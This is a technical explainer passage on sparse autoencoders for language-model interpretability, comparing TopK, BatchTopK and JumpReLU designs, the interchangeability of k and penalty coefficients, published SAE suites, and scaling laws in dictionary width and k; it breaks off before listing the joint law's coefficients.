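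At this width, TopK and Gated SAEs reached about the same error at the same L0, even though a Gated SAE still requires a search over λ. Fixing k was therefore not necessary for a low error. Both designs avoid penalising the values that go into the reconstruction, which may matter more than fixing k. Gao and colleagues still judged TopK the best overall, partly because it had a better trade-off between L0 and downstream loss than any of the others, including Gated. They also found that its lead over ReLU grew with width.

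### Changing k after training

An SAE trained with one k can be run with another, k′. Gao and colleagues tried this to find out whether TopK learns a progressive code, in which the largest latents give a rough reconstruction and each further latent improves it.

As k′, the number of latents kept at test time, increased, the reconstruction error fell until k′ was slightly above the k used in training, then rose substantially. The effect on downstream loss was milder. Makhzani and Frey found something similar in 2013, when their classifiers did slightly better with somewhat more active units than in training.

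Keeping more latents at test time than in training can make the reconstruction worse. Suppose two decoder columns, d₁ and d₂, have length one and an inner product of 0.8, the encoder uses the same directions, and x equals d₁. The scores are then 1 and 0.8. With k′ = 1, the reconstruction is d₁ and the error is zero. With k′ = 2, it is d₁ + 0.8d₂ and the squared error is 0.64, because the SAE adds the shared part twice. Training at k = 1 doesn't penalise the second score on this input, because that score never enters the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues describe the result as a sort of overfitting to k.

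Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up losses at two values of k:

L(k) + L(4k)/8.

For k = 32, the SAE must then reconstruct each input with 32 latents and also with 128, and the second error has an eighth of the weight. This was enough to give a progressive code over all k′, but the error at k itself was slightly higher.

Multi-TopK also lets a fixed threshold replace the fixed number of active latents after training, so that the number varies between tokens. With ordinary TopK, a threshold matched the error of a fixed k′ only when L0 was lower than in training, and had a higher error when L0 was higher. With Multi-TopK, the two error curves were almost identical. Gao and colleagues reported these experiments in their 2024 preprint but left them out of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

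### Dense latents at large k

TopK limits how many latents are active on each input, but not how often each latent is active across inputs. An SAE could meet the limit by using the same k latents every time. This works poorly when k is small, because a few fixed directions can't describe very different inputs. It works well as k approaches the dimension d of the activation vector, because the k directions that explain the most variance, much as in PCA, capture nearly all of it. A large dictionary then adds little.

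GPT-2 Small has d = 768, and Gao and colleagues found signs of this behaviour at k = 256 and clear evidence at k = 512. They looked at the 768 most frequently active latents in each SAE. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 512, these would each be active on about 1.6% of tokens if the SAE used all its latents equally, and on an average of 67% if it always used the same 512. The SAEs trained at k = 512 had many dense latents, which they found noticeably less interpretable, though they describe this impression as anecdotal. The error also became much less sensitive to width, and many of the trends relating error to k bent sharply, so Gao and colleagues restrict the joint scaling law to small k.

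Low reconstruction error can also be misleading when k is small and the dictionary is very wide. With k = 1 and an unlimited number of latents, an SAE could assign a separate direction to every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. Low error is evidence that the SAE has found structure only when k is well below d and the dictionary is too narrow to store the data.

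### The same k for every input

TopK also uses k latents for every token, however simple or complicated the token's activation vector is. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and call it "likely suboptimal", and some of their other results support them. In GPT-2 Small, later tokens in a passage were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because their activation vectors contain more features, while the first token was exceptionally easy.

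Because k is fixed, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' scores. A score of 0.5 may be high enough on one token but not on the next, where more latents score higher. The two densest latents in the GPT-2 Small SAEs seem to be affected by this. One is active on about 40% of tokens, more often later in the passage, and the other is active on about 35%, more often towards the beginning. Both looked as though they should have been active more often, and TopK was probably cutting off their weaker values. Gao and colleagues wrote that they would ideally constrain the expected L0 and let the number of active latents vary from token to token.

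## BatchTopK: one sparsity budget for a whole batch

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents at k and lets the number vary from input to input. It differs from TopK only in how the encoder selects latents. The method first appeared in a July 2024 forum post, *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*. The December paper by Bussmann and colleagues added a second language model and a comparison with JumpReLU.

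### Pooling the scores

The encoder computes n scores for each input, or nB for a batch of B inputs. TopK keeps the k largest scores for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the B×k largest across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. With B = 4,096, k = 32 and n = 12,288, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million scores.

A batch of two inputs is enough to show the difference. Suppose that k = 2, the dictionary's directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the encoder recovers each coefficient exactly. The first input has coefficients (5, 4, 3), and the second has (2, 0.5, 0.2).

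| Method | Kept from input 1 | Kept from input 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 0.5 | 3² + 0.2² = 9.04 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 |

Both methods use four latents, but TopK has to drop the 3 from the first input and keep the 0.5 in the second. With perpendicular directions, dropping a latent of value a adds exactly a² to the error, so keeping the B×k largest values gives the lowest total error possible with that many latents, which TopK can at best match. Real dictionaries contain overlapping directions, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them, and whether BatchTopK helps there has to be tested.

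BatchTopK reduces the total error across the batch, but the second input's error rises from 0.04 to 0.29 because its value of 0.5 is now below the cut-off for the whole batch. This cut-off works much like a penalty coefficient shared by all inputs.

Because the whole batch shares one cut-off, the scale of the inputs also matters. If the second input were ten times as large, its coefficients would be 20, 5 and 2, and BatchTopK would give it two latents instead of one, even though the relative sizes of the coefficients are the same. The July experiments normalised the activation vectors first, as Gao and colleagues had done. Without a step like this, BatchTopK would tend to give longer vectors more latents whether or not they contained more features.

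Pooling can also run along other dimensions. *Cross-Layer TopK* pools one token's scores over L layers and keeps the L×k largest, so each token has a fixed total of active latents, but the split between layers can vary. Before selecting, it multiplies each score by the length of everything the latent would write to the layers, so a latent with a modest score but a large effect can still be selected.

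### One threshold after training

With BatchTopK, which latents are active for an input depends on the other inputs in the batch. The second input in the example has one active latent when batched with the first, but it would have two in a batch of its own. This is awkward for interpretability, since a researcher who ran the same sentence in two batches could find different latents active. Batches in use also differ from training batches, which mix tokens from many texts. A researcher may want to analyse one document, whose tokens are related. If every token in the document needed many latents, an average of k would again be too few.

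Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold once training is over. They run the SAE on a number of batches, record the smallest positive value that survives in each, and take the average:

θ = E[min{z_ij : z_ij > 0}],

where z_ij is the value of latent j on input i and the expectation is over batches. If three batches had smallest survivors of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, θ would be 1.8. The encoder would then keep the 5, 4, 3 and 2 of the example in any batch.

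The result is a JumpReLU SAE, except that all latents share one threshold, which may suit some of them better than others. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs therefore differ mainly in how they are trained.

In training, BatchTopK with B = 1 is just TopK, and the cut-off changes with every input. As B grows, the cut-off varies less between batches and approaches the value that a share k/n of all scores exceed (0.26% for k = 32 and n = 12,288). *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* reports that the fixed threshold performed slightly better than selection by batch, and attributes this to each batch's cut-off being a noisy estimate of the same number. The post suggests a running average as a possible improvement, and lists the effect of batch size as an open question.

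Some later code estimates θ during training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the trainer starts tracking θ after 1,000 steps with a smoothing constant of 0.999. In a standard running average, that constant gives most of the weight to roughly the last thousand batches.

With a fixed threshold, the average number of active latents is no longer guaranteed to be k. It should stay close to k on text like the training data, but it can be higher or lower on other text. Comparisons of SAEs on new data should therefore use the L0 measured on that data, not the k in each SAE's name.

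### The experiments of 2024

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on one billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in sequences of at most 128 tokens. They set k to 16, 32 and 64, and searched for JumpReLU coefficients that gave about the same L0. The GPT-2 SAEs had four widths, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and the Gemma SAEs had 16,384.

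BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both models. On GPT-2 Small, it did so at every k tested with a width of 12,288, and in most comparisons across widths with k fixed at 32. Downstream loss generally improved as well.

BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 Small, it also had lower downstream loss at every k. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower downstream loss only at k = 16. JumpReLU had lower downstream loss at k = 32 and 64, despite its higher reconstruction error.

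These results make BatchTopK a sensible default over TopK, but they don't settle whether it is better than JumpReLU. All the SAEs used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the JumpReLU SAEs had no auxiliary loss. Google's later JumpReLU suite used a learning rate about a quarter as large, so JumpReLU might have done better with more tuning. The study also covers only one layer per model and reports no repeats with different random seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that a difference between designs means little if it is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same design, and that few comparisons have checked this rigorously. The July post said its single sweep "might definitely be a fluke". The December paper makes that less likely, since the advantage over TopK appeared again on Gemma.

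### Does the number of latents follow the content?

The proposed explanation for the gain is that some inputs contain a greater number of strongly active features than others. A histogram in the December paper partly supports this. The number of active latents per input ranged from 1 to more than 80, with a separate peak at the low end from the beginning-of-sequence token, where the model has not yet read any text.

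The opening marker is a clear example, but it can't account for much of the improvement. If BatchTopK uses one latent on the marker instead of 32, it frees 31 latents for the other 127 tokens in the sequence, or about a quarter of a latent each. If flexibility is the reason for the lower error, most of the benefit must come from moving latents between ordinary tokens. The histogram shows that the SAE does this, but not that the tokens with 80 active latents contain more features. This dictionary might just represent those tokens inefficiently.

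*BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* also shows that flexible selection has to be part of training. Applying the BatchTopK rule to an SAE trained with TopK gave poor results, and so did applying TopK to an SAE trained with BatchTopK. The first failure is probably due to the overfitting to k that Gao and colleagues described, since BatchTopK keeps some scores that TopK training never used. In the second case, TopK would keep only 32 latents for an input on which the SAE had learned to use 80, and would force dozens of extra latents onto the opening marker.

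Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether BatchTopK latents are interpretable. They expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two architectures are so similar. Their guess is reasonable, but the failed swap is a reason for caution because it shows that a small change in the selection rule alters what the SAE learns. The latents could still have much the same meanings and differ only in how their scores compare between inputs, which would be enough to make the swap fail.

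TopK's errors are not the lowest possible at a given width and average L0, so a scaling law fitted to TopK SAEs gives an upper bound on E(n, k) when k is an average. BatchTopK might follow a law of the same form with different constants, but the 2024 experiments were not designed to test this, as they used four widths at one value of k.

### What the SAE suites of 2025 and 2026 use

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so a few groups train whole suites and publish them for others to use. Three such suites from 2025 and 2026 all use designs other than BatchTopK.

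The largest is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. All of its SAEs are JumpReLU. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give as their first reason that JumpReLU has a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and error than other approaches. They also value the freedom to change the penalty. To reach a chosen L0, which they call L*, they replace the usual penalty with

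λ(2/L*)(L0 − L*)².

This pushes L0 down when it is above the target and up when it is below. More latents always improve reconstruction, so L0 should settle a little above L*, and closer to it for larger λ. The experimenter no longer has to search for the λ that gives the right L0. Avoiding that search was the main practical advantage that Bussmann and colleagues claimed for BatchTopK over JumpReLU.

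The penalty may discourage the variation in the number of active latents that distinguishes BatchTopK and JumpReLU from TopK. As McDougall and colleagues write the formula, L0 is the number of active latents for a single input. The average of (L0 − L*)² over inputs equals the squared distance of the mean L0 from L*, plus the variance of L0, so applying the penalty to each input would also penalize variance. Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring would avoid this.

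The other change to the penalty targets dense latents, which both TopK and BatchTopK allow. McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty on latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version of it eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Frequent latents scored slightly worse in their automated tests, in which a language model wrote an explanation of a latent and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training also used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. This is meant to reduce cases where a specific latent takes over inputs that a more general one should cover.

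Two groups at Alibaba have released SAE suites for the company's Qwen models, and they chose different kinds of SAE. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses TopK with k of 50 or 100. It covers every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, with SAE widths from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. The description of the training gives no reason for preferring TopK. It does report that AuxK kept the number of dead latents negligible in almost all of the SAEs, so this known weakness of TopK caused little trouble.

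In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of three smaller Qwen3 models. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights in the following months. They chose JumpReLU mostly because of Google's work, in which it had a slightly better trade-off than Gated and TopK SAEs and the first Gemma Scope (2024) had worked well in practice. They also point out that JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. They too set a target L0, of 80 or 160, with λ fixed at 1.

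BatchTopK shares that last property, and the comparison that He and colleagues cite does not include BatchTopK. Their stated reasons therefore favour JumpReLU over TopK, but not over BatchTopK. A more specific argument for JumpReLU is that one can add a frequency penalty, since its training method already supplies an approximate gradient for how often each latent is active.

BatchTopK is more common in papers whose authors train their own SAEs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) calls BatchTopK and JumpReLU the two state-of-the-art designs and studies both. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses BatchTopK with k = 20 and 16,384 latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trains BatchTopK SAEs with k = 80 and k = 160, and JumpReLU SAEs with the same values as sparsity targets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists JumpReLU as the design that needs the most tuning, which probably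 matters more to a small group than to a company preparing a large release.

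## How far k and the penalty coefficient are interchangeable

A trained BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold, although BatchTopK training fixes k and JumpReLU training fixes a penalty coefficient λ. This suggests that varying k and varying λ may produce the same set of solutions. We can check this exactly in a simplified case.

### Perpendicular directions

Take a fixed dictionary whose columns d₁, …, dₙ are orthonormal, meaning that they are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Suppose that x is an exact sum of these columns with coefficients cᵢ = dᵢ · x, none of them negative. The squared error is then a sum with one term for each latent:

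||x − x̂||² = Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)².

No term involves more than one latent, so we can choose each value separately.

With an L1 penalty, the cost of a latent is (c − z)² + λz. As in the earlier example of shrinkage, the best value is

z = max(c − λ/2, 0).

With a penalty on L0, a latent costs c² if it is off and λ if it is on, because an active latent can take the value c and leave no error. It should therefore be on when c² > λ:

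z = c if c > √λ, and z = 0 otherwise.

In signal processing, the L1 rule is called soft thresholding and the L0 rule is called hard thresholding. If exactly k latents must be active, each should again take the value c, which removes c² from the error, so keeping the k largest coefficients gives the lowest error.

For the coefficients (5, 3, 1), the results are:

| Rule | Latent values | Squared error |
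|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| L0 penalty, λ = 2 | (5, 3, 0) | 1 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | (5, 3, 0) | 1 |

In this setting, k and the L0 coefficient λ are interchangeable. All the rules select the same two latents. The L0 penalty gives the k = 2 solution for any λ between 1 and 9, and raising λ further gives the solutions for k = 1 and then k = 0.

The L1 penalty never reaches an error of 1 with two active latents. The smallest λ that turns off the third latent is 2, which also shrinks each of the other two by 1. In general, the L1 solution has an extra error of λ²/4 for every active latent.

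*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the same rules and shows how each one leads to an SAE encoder. It halves the squared error, so its thresholds are λ and √(2λ). The procedure starts with every latent at zero, takes one gradient step on the reconstruction error, and then applies the rule. One step of the right size reaches the best solution when the dictionary is orthonormal, but only approximates it when directions overlap. The SAE improves this approximation by learning the encoder weights.

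All of these rules also require latent values to be non-negative. If the coefficients were (5, −3, 1), TopK with k = 2 would keep 5 and 1, for a squared error of 9. AbsTopK, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the values with the largest magnitude regardless of sign, so it would keep 5 and −3, for a squared error of 1. Zhu and colleagues report that AbsTopK reconstructs better than TopK and JumpReLU in tests on four language models. An ordinary SAE can also represent both signs, but it needs two latents with opposite directions. The same n and k can therefore allow different sets of solutions, depending on whether latent values can be negative.

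### A price for each input or for each batch

TopK and BatchTopK differ only when there is more than one input. The earlier example had k = 2 and two inputs, with coefficients (5, 4, 3) and (2, 0.5, 0.2).

A Lagrange multiplier is a way to replace a constraint with a price. Instead of requiring a certain number of active latents, we charge λ for each one and adjust λ until the number comes out right. BatchTopK has one constraint for a batch of B inputs, so it needs one price:

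Σᵢ ||xᵢ − x̂ᵢ||² + λ(Σᵢ ||zᵢ||₀ − Bk).

Here ||zᵢ||₀ is the number of latents active on input i. The term λBk doesn't depend on the latents, so for a fixed λ this is the same problem as minimising the error with an L0 penalty. In the example, any λ between 0.25 and 4 keeps the same values as BatchTopK (5, 4, 3 and 2).

TopK constrains each input separately. Keeping exactly two latents requires a λ between 9 and 16 on the first input and between 0.04 and 0.25 on the second, so no single λ gives the TopK solution for both.

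Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give this account of the two designs, with one multiplier per input for TopK and one per batch for BatchTopK. They treat each SAE design as a prior, a set of assumptions about which latent values are probable before one sees the data. The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, under which small values are more probable than large ones. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU treat all values of an active latent as equally probable, and differ only in their assumptions about how many latents are active. This agrees with the orthonormal example, where L1 was the only rule that changed the values. (One of their formulas for BatchTopK penalises the absolute difference between each input's count and k. That would pull every input towards k, which a constraint on the average doesn't do. Their table of constraints has the correct form.)

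The multipliers also explain why TopK without an encoder bias acts like a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by input. In the orthonormal case, the square of this threshold is the input's multiplier. In the example, the multiplier is at least 9 for the first input and at most 0.25 for the second. Moving one latent from the second input to the first would reduce the total error by 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, which equals BatchTopK's advantage there.

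On real text, the penalty coefficient that corresponds to a fixed k may rise over the course of a passage. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many directions the activations of two language models use at each position, and the number grew steadily with position. With a fixed k, adding one more latent would therefore tend to reduce the error more on later tokens. Lubana and colleagues argue that BatchTopK and JumpReLU also fail to account for this growth, since their priors assume that the number of active latents has the same distribution at every position. But such a prior doesn't prevent an SAE from using more latents on later tokens, and if the penalty coefficient is the same for every token, the SAE will do so wherever the extra latents reduce the error enough.

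### When directions overlap

A dictionary with more columns than dimensions can't be orthonormal. Once directions overlap, a penalty may be unable to reach some values of k.

Suppose that x = d₁ + d₂, where both columns have length one and their inner product is −0.8. They point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel, so ||x||² is only 0.4. The best solution with one latent reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.36, while two latents reduce it to 0. With a price of λ per latent, the total costs are

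0.4 with no latents, 0.36 + λ with one, and 2λ with two.

One active latent gives a lower penalised loss than none only if λ < 0.04, and a lower penalised loss than two only if λ > 0.36. No λ meets both conditions, so the penalty never produces a solution with exactly one active latent. The solution instead switches from two latents to none as λ rises past 0.2, whereas a constraint of k = 1 gives one latent.

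In general, a penalty can reach only the convex part of a trade-off curve, where each further latent reduces the error by no more than the one before. An orthonormal dictionary always has a convex curve, because the latents with the largest coefficients are added first.

The solutions that a penalty misses are not especially good, though. If a batch contained many inputs like x and the budget were one latent per input on average, giving two latents to half of the inputs and none to the other half would reduce the average error from 0.36 to 0.2. A penalty can reach this mixture because using two latents and using none give the same total loss at λ = 0.2.

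Mixing inputs in this way assumes a fixed dictionary, but SAEs trained at different k have different dictionaries. In practice, the relevant curve is therefore E(n, k) as a function of k. This curve seems to be convex, because at a fixed, realistic width the joint scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted is a sum of two negative powers of k, and any such sum is convex. A well-trained SAE with an L0 penalty should therefore be able to reach any k in the range the law covers.

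The shape of the curve also determines which λ gives which k. The sum E(n, k) + λk is lowest where one more latent would reduce the error by about λ, so λ equals the steepness of the trade-off curve at k. If the error falls in proportion to k^(−a), λ is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and increasing k from 16 to 64 active latents divides λ by 4^(1+a).

The JumpReLU coefficients that Bussmann and colleagues found by trial allow a rough check. On GPT-2 Small they divided λ by 5, which implies an a of about 0.16, a plausible value. On Gemma 2 2B they divided it by 20, which implies an a of about 1.16. The part of the error that depends on k would then have to fall fivefold between 16 and 64 latents, far more than the joint scaling law predicts. Perhaps these SAEs had not reached the minimum of their training loss, in which case λ and k are less interchangeable in practice than in theory.

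Overlap also changes which latents a given penalty coefficient λ selects. With perpendicular directions, dropping a latent with value c always adds c² to the error. With overlapping directions, the increase depends on the other active latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in the JumpReLU paper that a latent's threshold settles where dropping the latent would raise the error by λ on average, over inputs whose score is right at the threshold. This threshold is √λ for every latent if the directions are orthonormal, but otherwise it can differ between latents. A BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all latents, so it could activate different latents from a JumpReLU SAE with the same dictionary and L0.

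### Re-solving for the latent values

The training rule also affects the dictionary. In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights are trained only on the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this is also true of the weights in a TopK SAE. In an L1 SAE, the penalty also acts on the encoder weights and lowers the score of every active latent.

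In the orthonormal example, L1 and TopK SAEs differ only in their latent values, so correcting (4, 2, 0) to (5, 3, 0) removes the difference. Trained SAEs also differ in other ways, because when Gao and colleagues re-solved for their latent values in the experiment described earlier, this closed only part of the gap.

The rest of the gap must come from the decoder directions and the selection of latents, which the experiment held fixed. Refining the latent values also noticeably improved the TopK SAEs' reconstruction error and downstream loss, although no penalty had shrunk those values.

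The gain in TopK SAEs shows that refinement corrects more than shrinkage. An encoder computes each latent's value separately instead of solving for the best combination, so the values are somewhat wrong whenever active directions overlap. ReLU SAEs have this problem too, so shrinkage probably accounts for only part of their gain. Refinement consistently raised latent values only in ReLU SAEs, which is better evidence of shrinkage than the size of the improvement.

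*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the experiment on a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The SAEs had 128 latents, about four of them active. Refinement reduced the L1 SAE's error by 91.2% and raised its active values by 22.5% on average. In the TopK SAE, it reduced the error by 64.8% but changed the average value by only 0.05%.

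This confirms that L1 shrinks latent values and TopK does not, but the rest of the result differs from Gao and colleagues' finding. In Bal's main comparison, the average error was about 0.014 for L1 and 0.011 for TopK. A 91.2% reduction would leave the L1 SAE with an error of about 0.001, lower than TopK's even after refinement. Correcting the values therefore seems to close the whole gap in the toy network. That may be because four adjustable values can fit much of an eight-dimensional vector almost regardless of which latents are active. Four values would fit far less of a 768-dimensional vector, so I would give more weight to the result from language models.

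Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs with a weak L1 penalty, which leaves many latents active, and then kept only the k largest values at test time. This sometimes gave a lower error than training with a penalty strong enough to produce the same L0.

The orthonormal example shows why this can work. With λ = 0.4, the L1 solution for (5, 3, 1) is (4.8, 2.8, 0.8). Keeping the two largest values gives (4.8, 2.8, 0), with an error of 0.04 + 0.04 + 1 = 1.08. Setting λ = 2 also leaves two active latents, but the error is 3. The method isn't always better, presumably because a dictionary trained under a weak penalty represents each input with many latents and loses accuracy when most of them are removed.

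For these ReLU SAEs, a fixed k and a fixed threshold at test time gave nearly the same error curve. Once the dictionary was fixed, how the active latents were limited mattered much less than the penalty used in training.

### Aiming a penalty at a chosen L0

Gemma Scope 2 used a squared penalty to steer JumpReLU SAEs to a chosen L0. The JumpReLU paper had already described a version of it in July 2024, five months before Bussmann and colleagues presented direct control of L0 as an advantage of BatchTopK over JumpReLU:

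λ(||z||₀ / L* − 1)²,

where L* is the desired L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried it on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1 for every target. The SAEs finished training with L0 values close to their targets, and their trade-off curve was similar to the one for the usual L0 penalty.

This penalty sets the price of a latent during training. When the count is above the target, one more latent costs about

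2λ(||z||₀ − L*) / L*².

The price rises with the count until it matches the amount by which the next latent would reduce the error.

If training applies the penalty to each input, the formula also closely resembles TopK's constraint. Lubana and colleagues use a penalty on (||z||₀ − k)² to express the rule that every input must have k active latents. But a JumpReLU SAE can't give every input the same number of active latents, as TopK does, because its thresholds don't change from one input to the next.

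A penalty controls L0 less reliably than selection does. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of the same penalty with a target L0 of 256 and noise added to the latents' scores. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, and at another level it was 30% above the target. TopK and BatchTopK kept the required number throughout, as they always do in training. The conditions were deliberately difficult, but the results show why it is worth checking the L0 that a JumpReLU SAE actually reaches. Of the JumpReLU SAEs, only those with an L0 between 240 and 320 could be included in a fair comparison of reconstructions.

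Direct control of L0 is not unique to TopK. *SynthSAEBench* uses an automatic tuner that adjusts the penalty to bring both L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to a chosen L0. However, controlling L0 does not remove the weaknesses of the L1 penalty. In one of the paper's tests on artificial data with a deep hierarchy of features, every SAE had an L0 of 25, and the L1 SAE still performed poorly on all measures, including reconstruction. In another test, with very large variation in feature strength, the L1 SAE did match the true feature directions best.

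### New solutions and new labels

Dropping the L1 penalty on the values used in the reconstruction was the change that clearly altered the solutions. It removed shrinkage and also led to better directions or better selections of latents, since refining the values did not close the gap on language models.

An L0 penalty and an average k are much closer to being interchangeable. They have the same solutions when the dictionary is fixed and orthonormal. The remaining differences come from overlapping dictionary directions and from training.

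Fixing k for every input restricts the solutions and tends to raise the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK at nine sites in Gemma 2 9B. They trained each SAE, with about 131,000 latents, on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU's error was equal to TopK's or slightly lower. So a tuned L0 penalty can match TopK's error, but the L1 penalty that TopK replaced cannot.

This has a consequence for scaling laws. Suppose that, ignoring the floor, the lowest error is

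E(n, k) = A n^(−b) k^(−a),

and that an experimenter holds an L0 coefficient λ fixed while widening the dictionary. Minimising E + λk over k shows that the number of active latents falls as n^(−b/(1+a)) and that the error falls with the same exponent, b/(1+a). The experimenter would still find a power law in n, but with a smaller exponent than b, because the wider SAEs would also be sparser. With a = 0.16, the exponent would be about 14% smaller.

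A smooth scaling law could therefore have appeared without k. Anthropic researchers had already studied SAE scaling laws using a loss that combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

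## The scaling law in dictionary width and k

Jack Lindsey and four colleagues published the Anthropic study as a short note in *Circuits Updates* in April 2024, two months before the OpenAI paper. They wanted to know how much extra compute improves an SAE, and how to split that compute between more latents and longer training.

### Scaling L1 dictionaries

Lindsey's group trained L1 SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They judged each SAE by its training loss, the squared error plus five times the sum of the latent values. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a wider SAE gets fewer steps on a fixed compute budget. The group varied the number of latents and the number of steps to find the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. Researchers had already used this approach to choose the size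 of language models.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. When they split each compute budget optimally between latents and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power of compute. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the number of steps and the learning rate for their widest SAE, which had about 34 million latents. Larger SAEs reached lower losses, as the trend implied, but most of the latents in the widest one were dead, compared with 2% in an SAE with a million latents.

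A loss that adds reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty is hard to interpret. It can fall because the reconstruction improves, the latent values shrink, or both. It can also stay nearly the same while L0 changes a lot. A companion note in the Anthropic update describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

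A further problem is that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, as Lindsey's group pointed out. The group found similar trends with other weightings of error and sparsity. They could study how the loss falls at a coefficient of 5 or at a coefficient of 10, but they could not put both on one scale to study how width and sparsity act together. They chose the coefficient by looking at which features were most useful.

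Fixing k removed both problems. Gao and colleagues could hold k at 32, vary only the width, and plot reconstruction error alone. A normalised MSE of 0.4 also means the same thing at k = 32 as at k = 128, so one formula can cover both.

### Two training regimes

The error of an SAE also depends on how long it trains. Gao and colleagues studied two regimes, which they call L(C) and L(N).

L(C) follows the Anthropic approach. It gives the lowest error reachable with an amount of compute C, whether or not the SAE has finished learning. For GPT-4 they obtained

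L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084),

where C is a fraction of the compute that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. At one hundred-thousandth of that compute, the formula gives an error of about 0.24. Ten times as much compute reduces the second term by about 18%. The smallest SAEs did not follow the trend.

Gao and colleagues called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A language model's users want its predictions, so it makes sense to choose the model size that gives the lowest prediction loss for a given amount of compute. An SAE's users don't need its reconstructions, because they already have the original activations. They want the latents, and a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee better latents when the SAEs have different widths.

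A wider SAE has an easier task because its latents form a looser bottleneck. With k = 32, the choice of active latents can convey about 426 bits per token when the SAE has 131,072 latents and about 522 bits when it has 1,048,576. The wider SAE can therefore pass about 96 more bits per token to its decoder, not counting the latent values. Choosing the width with the lowest error favors this extra capacity whether or not the additional latents are meaningful.

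For L(N), Gao and colleagues trained each SAE until its error had nearly stopped falling, regardless of how much compute this took. This estimates the best reconstruction that their training method can achieve at each width. Errors at different widths are still not a fair measure of latent quality, but here they don't use those errors to pick a width. In practice, they would have preferred to train for a number of tokens between those of the two regimes.

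L(N) also depends less on training settings. Batch size substantially affected L(C), but SAEs with different batch sizes converged to about the same error when the other settings were suitable. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, also affected L(C) but not L(N). L(N) is therefore the better candidate for a law about activations, though it still depends on the architecture and on how well the optimiser works.

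### The cost of convergence

Wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. In one learning-rate sweep, SAEs with widths from 2,048 to 65,536 took 0.6 billion to 7.9 billion tokens to converge. Across their experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens grew with width n approximately as n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. They warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the token count depends on the learning rate and they tried only a few.

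With an exponent of 0.65, an SAE eight times as wide needs about 3.9 times as many tokens. Since each token also takes about eight times as much compute, the total compute rises about 31-fold.

The number of tokens therefore grows more slowly than the number of latents. A latent learns from the main loss only when it is active, and the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. When the width grows eightfold and the tokens only 3.9-fold, the average latent is active on about half as many tokens during training. Gao and colleagues conclude that the trend must break at some width, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

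The tokens need not all be new. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that quality depends mainly on the number of distinct activations, and that an SAE can reuse them for the rest of training with negligible loss of quality. In their experiments on several kinds of SAE, including TopK, this cut activation storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Convergence still takes the same number of training steps.

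### The joint law

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the errors of converged GPT-4 SAEs with different n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The logarithms are natural, and the coefficients are:

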